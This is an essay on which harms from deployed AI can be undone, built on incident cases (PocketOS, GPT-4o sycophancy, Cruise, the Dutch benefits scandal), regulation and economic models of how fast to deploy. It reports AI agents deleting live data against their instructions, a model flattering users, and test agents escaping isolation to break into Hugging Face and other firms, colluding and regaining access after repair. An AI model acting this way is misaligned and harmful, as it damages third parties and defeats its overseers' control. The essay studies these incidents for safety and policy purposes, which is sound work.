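| Undo from the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

The rule discarded far less work than starting again and produced about the same quality, with a difference small enough to be chance. Undoing mattered most when the new request ruled something out. In those runs, the agent scored 2.72 with the rule and 1.92 when it carried on regardless. When the user only added a requirement, the two scores were almost identical.

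The test conditions favoured the rule. In the one run the paper describes in detail, the user's change came immediately after the conflicting action, so the agent had only one step to undo. A user who objected ten steps later would have lost much more work. The researchers had also labelled every tool with its class. The tools were simulations, so the tests don't show how often a real cancellation fails.

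### One command, one database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was running in Cursor's editor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes at length from posts by the company's founder, Jer Crane. According to him, it happened as follows:

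1. The agent was doing a routine task in the *staging* environment, a test version of the system, when a login detail didn't match.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.
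4. It sent a single deletion command. The volume contained the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place. Both disappeared within about nine seconds.

Accounts of the outcome differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports "significant data loss". Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

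Both companies later reported that the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane says Railway's chief executive had just told him the data were back. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is running again "with all their data". Only Railway has said that the recovery was complete, but Crane's message doesn't contradict it. The mistake therefore seems to have caused days of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, not a permanent loss of data.

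The deletion was recoverable because of how Railway stored the data. If Crane had deleted the same volume on Railway's website, he would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead used the API, the interface through which programs send commands, where deletion took effect immediately and customers couldn't reverse it. But Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of hardware failure or disaster, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which copies Railway used to restore the data.

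For about three days, the deletion seemed irreversible to Crane, although Railway was able to reverse it. Railway later gave its API the same 48-hour deletion delay as its website and delayed the deletion of backups too. If the same agent sent the same command with the same token today, the owner could undo it.

### Where the other copies were

Keeping several copies of data doesn't guarantee recovery if one mistake can delete them all. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted the data of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, with no AI agent involved. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), Google's practice of keeping copies in different regions did not stop the deletion. The fund recovered because it had a backup with another company, which the system that deleted the data could not reach.

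A software developer reported in September 2026 that he had no such copy. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy his files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the test copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led back to the live files. When the agent cleared out the old test copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. This also destroyed the stored history in Git, which could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents.

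The only source for this account is one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. If it is accurate, the precaution failed. A disposable copy protects the original only if the agent cannot reach the original from the copy.

The cause of another reported loss is in dispute. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing its own sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the TV show *The Challenge* from a production company's server. The broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Its programme director also blamed a failed backup system.

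The raw footage survived, so the editors can edit the season again. But TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports a loss of several hundred days of work, and TV4 has postponed the premiere from November to 2027. A working backup would have made this a short interruption, whoever or whatever deleted the edit.

### What retraining could have changed

Retraining might have made some of these mistakes less likely. Developers could train a model not to use a token it finds in an unrelated file, to check which system a volume belongs to before deleting it, and to test whether a folder is a link before emptying it. These habits would also be useful in many other situations.

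Instructions alone would not be reliable enough, because models sometimes break rules they already have. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, its reply cited an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since the model wrote it afterwards, but it does suggest that the rule was there. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped live data on more than 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes, despite an instruction not to proceed without human approval (Fortune, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar mistake by a successor to the model in the PocketOS case.

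Retraining the model could not have restored any files or revealed whether Railway had another copy. It would also have changed only the models that one developer retrained, whereas Railway's 48-hour delay applies to every agent, script and person that deletes a volume there. If TV4's account of its lost season is right, that case involved no model to retrain.

Suppose agents delete 1,000 volumes a year by mistake and no one can restore them. Retraining that prevents 90% of these mistakes leaves 100 permanent losses. Delaying permanent deletion long enough for owners to notice 95% of the mistakes leaves 50, even without retraining. Doing both leaves five. The effects multiply because retraining makes mistakes rarer and the delay makes each one less likely to be permanent.

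### Do confirmation prompts help?

Crane complained that Railway's API had no confirmation step, not even a request to type "DELETE", but an agent could have typed the word itself. A confirmation is a safeguard only if someone other than the agent has to give it and knows what they are approving. By its own account, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. If it had asked Crane for permission to delete a test volume, he might well have agreed. A useful prompt would have shown him Railway's records for the volume instead of the agent's guess.

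Anthropic's study measured how people use these approval prompts. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users. Among Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks.

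Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, and it argues against rules that would require approval for every action. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its figures make the argument plausible. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and a user has to approve every call, only about one prompt in 125 concerns an irreversible action. Reading them all carefully would be hard. A system that asks only about actions that are hard to undo, such as the classifier by Waghmare and Sufi, interrupts the user far less.

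The agent can also stop and ask the user before it acts. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and about 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

These figures measure how often people switch prompts off, not how often prompts prevent harmful actions or whether watching the agent works better. A person needs time to interrupt the agent, and in the worst cases there was hardly any. The PocketOS deletion was a single command, and the developer's cleanup removed several hundred files a second. A person could have prevented either loss only before the command was sent. If there had been a delay before the data were erased, a person could also have reversed the deletion afterwards.

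## Which harms of deployed AI systems can be put right?

PocketOS recovered its database because Railway still had a copy. When an AI system harms people, there is usually no earlier state to restore, and an average over all users can hide the harm.

Suppose an assistant serves a million households and each gains 10 a year from it. One error then costs one household 100,000. The households together are still 9.9 million better off that year, and the developer recovers from the mistake by correcting the fault and carrying on. The household that suffered the error is in a trap, because it would need 10,000 years of ordinary benefits to make up the loss.

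The developer could pay the household 100,000, which is 1% of the year's gains, if money can compensate for the loss. But if the error blinded someone, no payment can restore their sight, however much the developer learns.

### Four questions to ask about a harm

Four questions help to separate the harms that retraining can deal with from the rest:

- *Restoration:* can the people harmed get back what they lost, or something equally good?
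- *Detection:* does anyone notice the fault before many copies repeat it?
- *Withdrawal:* does the harm stop when the developer withdraws the system?
- *Scale:* how much does one event cost, compared with everything people gain from the system?

Detection and scale correspond to the two quantities in Christiano's low-stakes argument, the latency and the largest loss from one decision. Restoration and withdrawal concern the error's remaining effects on the world, which retraining doesn't change.

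A bad answer to one question may not matter much. Millions of copies of a music recommender could suggest the wrong songs for months, and each error would do almost no harm. But a single severe error can outweigh all of a system's benefits. Suppose an assistant gives a billion answers a day, each worth one cent. Its benefits are then worth $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. An error that costs $10 million cancels one day's benefits, and one that costs $200 billion cancels about 55 years' worth.

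### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the release began.

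OpenAI's tests had missed the fault. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. But users' approval was part of the problem, because the update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. As with the workshop's faulty parts counter, more readings of the same kind would probably have confirmed the error. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it went ahead with the update.

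The update reached all users within two days, so many copies of the model had repeated the fault before it was detected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread user complaints, including some that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

Withdrawing the new model worked well because OpenAI had kept the earlier version and could restore it without retraining. For most users, the harm was a few days of bad answers. But restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already left a job or stopped a treatment with the new one's encouragement. OpenAI's account gives no figure for estimating how many users made serious decisions of that kind, but at an invented rate of one in a million, there would have been about 500.

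This case comes closest to a low-stakes setting, because a typical error did little harm and the correction took days. But the people bad advice could hurt most were probably the least able to ignore it, and we can learn little about them from an average over 500 million users.

### A driverless car that moved after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

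In November, Cruise filed a recall with the US road-safety regulator covering all 950 of its cars, and corrected the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision. In the recall report, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

These figures show why nobody had found the fault earlier. The fleet had driven about five million miles without human drivers, and at Cruise's estimated rates, the fault had only a 5 to 39% chance of appearing at all over that distance. Without the correction, a fleet that drove a billion miles a year would have 10 to 100 such collisions a year. By the standards of learning theory, the correction was a success, because the developer observed one error and changed every copy before a second accident of the same kind.

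The woman was still seriously injured. News organisations reported that Cruise agreed to pay her between $8 million and $12 million, which may cover her care and lost income but doesn't undo the injury. The safety of later pedestrians doesn't make up for her loss, because they are different people.

Cruise didn't recover either. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the department concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video without saying that the car had dragged the woman. It also found that connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing the full video. Cruise had not regained the permits when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise therefore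 lost the permits because of its own conduct as well as the software fault, and no software update could have restored the regulators' trust.

### Dutch families accused of fraud

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the state could correct some of the harm but took years to do so. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to pay back their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority began using a model in 2013 that learned from past applications to give new ones a risk score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing why the model had scored them so highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality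 was unlawful and discriminatory.

The model was only one cause, because it was used to select whom officials examined, and people decided what happened next. For years, the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law as requiring parents who couldn't account for a small part of their own contribution to repay the whole benefit. Officials also picked out some groups of families without the model, as in an investigation of a childminding agency that began before 2014. A perfectly accurate risk score would have spared many families a check, but it wouldn't have changed the penalty for a minor error.

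Detection was slow, even though those affected could plainly see the signs. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on 232 families in August 2017 and called for compensation. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law only in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

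The authority could have used the families' complaints as feedback to correct the system, but it tended to treat them as objections from people it already suspected. An error can last much longer when it discredits the people who report it than when everyone can see it. Retraining the model on the authority's decisions would have made the error worse, because those decisions recorded many innocent families as cases of abuse.

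Withdrawing the model stopped it from selecting more families, but the debts the state had already imposed kept growing. The government later offered recognised victims at least €30,000 and cancelled many debts. This repaid some families more than they had lost in benefits, but it came too late for those who had meanwhile lost a home or a marriage, or had missed years of their children's lives.

It is hard to tell how much of this the scandal caused. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 2,000 children of affected families whom the authorities had removed from their homes. When it compared these families with similar ones, it found no indication that the scandal had made such measures more common. The figure therefore doesn't measure the damage, though it does show how vulnerable many of the families were.

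### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests run by the agents' developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure how well their models can attack computers, to learn which safeguards a model needs before release. These tests should be isolated from the internet.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

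Hugging Face could repair most of this. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that by 16 July the company had rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It had found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models or datasets, but was still checking whether customers' data were affected. According to Elastic, a security company, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was solutions to security exercises in five datasets. Replacing a stolen credential makes it useless, but no equivalent remedy exists for a private file that somebody has copied. The agents had also put some private data into public datasets, where outsiders could have copied them.

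Detection failed repeatedly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the problem in its title, and OpenAI's reports supply the dates:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the activity; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
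| 4–6 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI closes the routes it has found |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents are back on the internet a day later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents |

OpenAI traced the attack to the agents 55 days after they first reached the internet on 26 May, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but the company tested the monitors on records of an incident it already understood.

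The copies also worsened each other's behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two staff members from the evaluation organisation and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. An error by one agent could therefore become an instruction for hundreds of others, in addition to the usual worry that copies will make the same error because they share a network.

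Withdrawing the research model was harder than switching off a chatbot update. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal system. From 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and started to rebuild the affected systems. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but six days later it found another version still running. All these copies were on OpenAI's own computers, where they should be easiest to find. OpenAI also paused part of its training.

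METR and Redwood's investigation didn't cover the extent of the damage or the quality of the repairs. The public has to rely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for that information. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, although each could contradict the other.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had led to unauthorised access to three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

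In one run, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Removing the package stopped new downloads but did not help the 15 systems that had already run it, whose owners had to find out what had happened before they could respond.

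Anthropic considers another incident the most serious. In four runs of the same test, the model attacked the same real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, the day after it started looking. The two organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Without the review, they might never have learned of the intrusions.

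All of these runs were tests, not work for customers, so a developer might have classed them as low-stakes. That classification depended on isolation, because without it a single decision could cause a greater loss than losing a test run. The safety argument by Buhl and colleagues also relies on isolation, and the 2026 intrusions show why a developer has to test that assumption separately.

### Leaked data, weapons and loss of control

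The remaining harms differ in how much of the damage anybody has observed.

**Leaked personal data.** In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The company took the service offline and fixed the bug within hours. This stopped the leak but couldn't undo the exposure that had already happened.

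Whether the harm from a data leak can be put right depends on the kind of data. A bank can replace a leaked card number, and the customer may lose nothing, but no one can replace a medical history or date of birth. Once outsiders have copied that information, its owner can't get it back, just as a developer can't recall published model weights. The leak is often well documented, but estimates of the later damage are mostly projections, because people defrauded years later rarely know where the criminal got their information.

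**Help with mass-casualty weapons.** There is no public record of a mass-casualty attack that succeeded because an AI system helped the attacker. The argument that one could happen rests on tests of models' knowledge and on assumptions about who would use it. If one did happen, the answers to all four questions would be bad. Nobody could bring back the dead. The developer might detect the fault only after the attack, perhaps months after the attacker's conversation with the system. Withdrawing the model wouldn't remove instructions from the attacker's computer or stop a disease from spreading. And the harm from one event could outweigh everything people had gained from the system.

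Safeguards that almost always work can still let through a request that leads to an attack. If 10,000 people a year ask for dangerous help and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them, ten still get an answer. If none of the ten has the skill or materials to use it, nothing happens and the developer doesn't learn about the gap. Retraining after an attack might protect against the next one, but the safeguards are meant to prevent the first.

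**Loss of control** means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. There is now evidence for part of this. OpenAI's agents took actions nobody had asked for, worked around technical barriers, and regained access after a repair. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says its models are reaching capabilities that could allow real loss of control. But OpenAI did shut the agents down, and some of them refused to take part in the attack. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape its test environment.

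A permanent loss of control is a projection from these incidents. It would require a system that can keep running on computers its developer can't reach, or prevent people from acting against it, for as long as it matters. The intrusions make some of the steps more plausible, but they don't establish how probable the whole sequence is. If it happened, the developer by definition couldn't withdraw the system, so every remedy that starts with withdrawal would fail.

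### The harms side by side

The entries for weapons and loss of control describe what would happen if the event occurred.

| Harm | Restoration | Detection before many repeats | Harm stops on withdrawal | One event against total benefits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | For most users | No, but within days | Yes, except for decisions already made | Very small | Documented; serious cases not counted |
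| Cruise collision | Only partly, through money | Yes | Yes for others; the injury remains | Small overall, severe for one person | Documented |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Only partly, and years late | No | No, debts continued | Ruinous for many families | Documented; the model was one cause among several |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Mostly, except for copied data | No | Only after a search for leftover keys and copies | Moderate | Documented, mainly by the companies |
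| Malicious package | Credentials yes, copied data no | No | No, it had already run on 15 systems | Small to moderate | Documented by Anthropic |
| Leaked personal data | Card numbers yes, medical history no | Varies | Only for new leaks | Small to large | Leaks documented, much later misuse projected |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | No | Possibly not before an attack | No | Could exceed all benefits | Projected |
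| Loss of control | No, if permanent | Unknown | No | Could exceed all benefits | Early signs documented, the event projected |

The scale column reflects the developer's point of view, because it compares a loss with everybody's gains, while the restoration column reflects the victim's. The columns differ most on the Cruise collision, which was a small loss relative to the promise of safer driving but changed one woman's life. A developer who looks only at scale will class such harms as acceptable errors to learn from. Accepting them may be right for a society, as it is when people build roads knowing that some will die on them. But then somebody other than the developer has to be able to object, and the injured need a claim to compensation that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

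### How rules define irreversible harm

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on *high-risk* uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the high-risk list. When it does, it must consider, among other criteria, how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, taking into account the technical means available. Under the Act, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

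This wording prevents a company from arguing that a wrongful refusal of benefits is harmless because an official can easily reverse it. The Dutch case supports the rule, since reversing the decision didn't reverse its effects. The rule is also blunt, because it puts a week's delay in correcting a minor breach of someone's rights in the same category as a death. That matters less because reversibility is only one of several criteria the Commission has to weigh, including how severe the harm is and how many people it affects.

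Article 3 uses irreversibility differently. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) quote its definition of a *serious incident*, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
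- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "irreversible" applies only to infrastructure, so a serious injury counts even if the patient recovers fully. A two-day power cut after which everything works again might not count under the infrastructure heading, but it would still count if somebody died.

The irreversibility condition is also hard to apply in time. Under the Act's reporting rules for high-risk systems, a provider has up to 15 days to report most serious incidents but only two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. PocketOS's founder didn't know for about three days whether his company's deleted data could be recovered. A provider facing similar uncertainty would have to report before it knew whether the disruption was irreversible, or risk missing the two-day deadline.

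OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a much higher threshold for which dangerous capabilities the company tracks before releasing a model. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure can prevent it once it has begun. A sudden harm can therefore meet this criterion even if people can later repair it.

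The harm must also be severe, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a system gives a billion answers a day and each is worth one cent, it would take several decades to produce benefits equal to the lower end of that dollar range. The framework therefore targets events that could do more harm than all of a system's good, and it tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

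None of the four cases reaches this level. An injury to one pedestrian can't reach it, and a scandal that harms thousands of families over several years probably doesn't, even if the families never recover. That is reasonable for a framework about catastrophes, as long as nobody takes "not irremediable" in OpenAI's sense to mean that the victims can be compensated. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, which considers harm from the perspective of the person affected, both would count as hard to reverse.

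### Has deployment been worth the harm?

Developers can point to a fairly good record so far. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, Cruise corrected its whole fleet after one collision, and Hugging Face rebuilt its systems. Each event also revealed something that tests had missed. OpenAI writes that its evaluations can't catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems. Anthropic draws "cautious optimism" from its three incidents, partly because its newest model stopped without intervention once it identified its target as real, while the oldest continued. It adds that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

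On this view, a developer that waited until its tests were complete would never release the system, because nobody is likely to write a test for a kind of harm they haven't thought of. Meanwhile, people would lose the system's benefits. The GPT-4o case supports this argument well because the fault was subtle, many users exposed it quickly, and the correction was available immediately.

The record is weaker evidence about harms that nobody could contain. If a hundred serious incidents have passed without a catastrophe, as many as about 3% of such incidents could still end in one, by the same rule that applies to test runs without a failure. This estimate assumes that later incidents resemble earlier ones, but the systems are becoming more capable. The record also omits incidents that nobody noticed. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them after another company's disclosure,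 more than three months after the earliest may have occurred.

Developers also learned less from deployment than this argument suggests, because people had often seen the problem before the worst of the harm. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering update. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Dutch ombudsman described the families' situation more than three years before the government resigned. In these cases, acting on a warning would have prevented more harm than learning from the damage afterwards. The Cruise collision is different, since five million miles of driving might easily have passed without a warning.

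## How should an irreversible risk change the pace of deployment?

A developer that suspects a system has a dangerous fault can release it now or wait to learn more. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation approves the release if the expected gains exceed the expected losses. If nobody can undo the release, this calculation leaves out the value of keeping the choice open, because a developer that waits can still release the system later with better information.

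### The value of keeping the option open

Economists first worked this out in 1974 for choices such as whether to develop a wild valley, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and in separate work by Claude Henry. An owner who leaves the valley alone can still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If the owner expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, called *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

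Suppose an AI system yields 10 in each of two periods, but deploying it at all has a 0.1 probability of causing a permanent loss of 120.

- Deploying now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 120 = 8, so the ordinary calculation approves it.
- If the developer waits one period and learns the truth, it deploys only a safe system. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is better.
- If only deployment reveals the truth, the developer knows no more after waiting than before. Deploying for the one remaining period would be worth 10 − 12 = −2, so it would never deploy. Waiting is worth 0, and deploying now wins.

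Now suppose the harm is reversible. A faulty system causes a single loss of 12, and the developer withdraws it after the first period. A safe system still yields 20, and a faulty one yields 10 − 12 = −2. Deploying now is therefore worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 2 = 17.8, while waiting is worth at most 9.

When the permanent loss is included, waiting to learn the truth is better whenever the probability of harm is above 9.1%, whereas the ordinary calculation favors deployment up to 16.7%. But if an investigation would find an existing fault only half the time, waiting is worth just 3.5. Waiting is at least as good as deploying now only if the investigation would find the fault at least 91% of the time.

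Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value that investors use. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. In this example it is 9, because waiting without learning is worth nothing. The investors' option value is the net advantage of waiting over deploying now, which is 9 − 8 = 1. A developer choosing a release date needs the investors' measure, because quasi-option value doesn't subtract the benefits of deploying now.

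*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the argument for waiting holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

A limited trial can provide the information without risking the full loss. Suppose the developer releases the system to 1% of users in the first period, the harm is proportional to the number of users, and the trial reveals whether the system is safe. The trial earns 0.1 and has an expected loss of 0.12. Being able to deploy only a safe system in the second period is worth 9. The total is 8.98, almost as good as learning whether the system is safe without any deployment.

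But if a single user can trigger the full loss of 120, the trial has the same expected loss as a full release and earns almost nothing in the first period. Its total value is −1.9, even if everyone uses the system in the second period. Small trials therefore work much better for harms that grow with use, such as bad advice, than for harms that one copy can cause alone.

### Does time or use reveal the harm?

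Two economic models of AI lead to different advice because their assumptions about learning differ. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown time. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. People learn about this risk by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none will come, however few sectors have switched.

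A sector should switch when

extra output now > μ · λ · η · *L*.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back, and *L* is the long-run loss from being stuck. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is one half. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 8.4%. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and adoption typically speeds up as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

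Faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption because the potential damage grows along with the technology. In the most dangerous sector, a disaster would cause damage of five times output. In year 20, switching that sector to the slower-improving technology would raise its yearly output by 13% but carry an expected loss of 78% of that output. With the faster-improving technology, the gain is 43% and the expected loss is over 600%. Distant losses count almost as much as immediate ones because the discount rate of 4% is close to the growth rate of 3.8%, so the 60-year figure depends heavily on the gap between these rates. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

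Companies that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on its use or a *regulatory sandbox*, which lets less dangerous sectors adopt it freely but makes the others wait until a set date.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover a harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering an existing harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who adopt the technology.

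Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 50 per period. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If adoption is reversible, the threshold over two periods rises to 33%, because full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can stop if it is. At a probability of 30%, they lose 5 on average in the first period but gain 7 on average in the second.

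If adoption is irreversible, partial adoption can be best. When the probability of harm is 18%, people who can't learn should adopt fully, while those who can learn should start at about 57% adoption. When it is 22%, people who can't learn should not adopt at all, while those who can should start at about 44%.

Gans compares learning from use with what he calls *lab learning*, which needs no adoption. The table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. An optimist is someone who would adopt without further information.

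| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to delay fits a technology that people can learn about in the lab but can't reverse once it is adopted. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans expects lab learning to work for products such as drugs, but less well for technologies that change how people behave. OpenAI's tests missed that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, which fits that view. The intrusions of 2026 happened in tests that weren't isolated, so other organisations were harmed as the developers learned about the danger.

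Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* argues for small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms early enough to limit the damage. But under Gans's own assumption about learning, very small experiments teach us little. In the earlier example with a 10% risk, a trial on 1% of users that found no harm would lower the probability of harm only to 9.9%. The trial would have to cover more than 18% of users before such a result justified releasing the system to the rest.

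In later work, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance. This finding is less convincing for very large harms, because a company worth 1 billion that risks causing 100 billion in damage can lose at most a hundredth of that amount.

### A limit that rises with the evidence

In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people can learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time, and a company can increase the technology's scale but never reduce it. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it captures a large share of the gains.

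The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows. It bars the company from going faster than that, and revises the cap as evidence comes in. A company that goes slower must see some value in waiting, and because it is more willing to take risks than the public, its caution benefits the public too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this *adaptive speed limit* gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or wants. If there are finitely many possible scales, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

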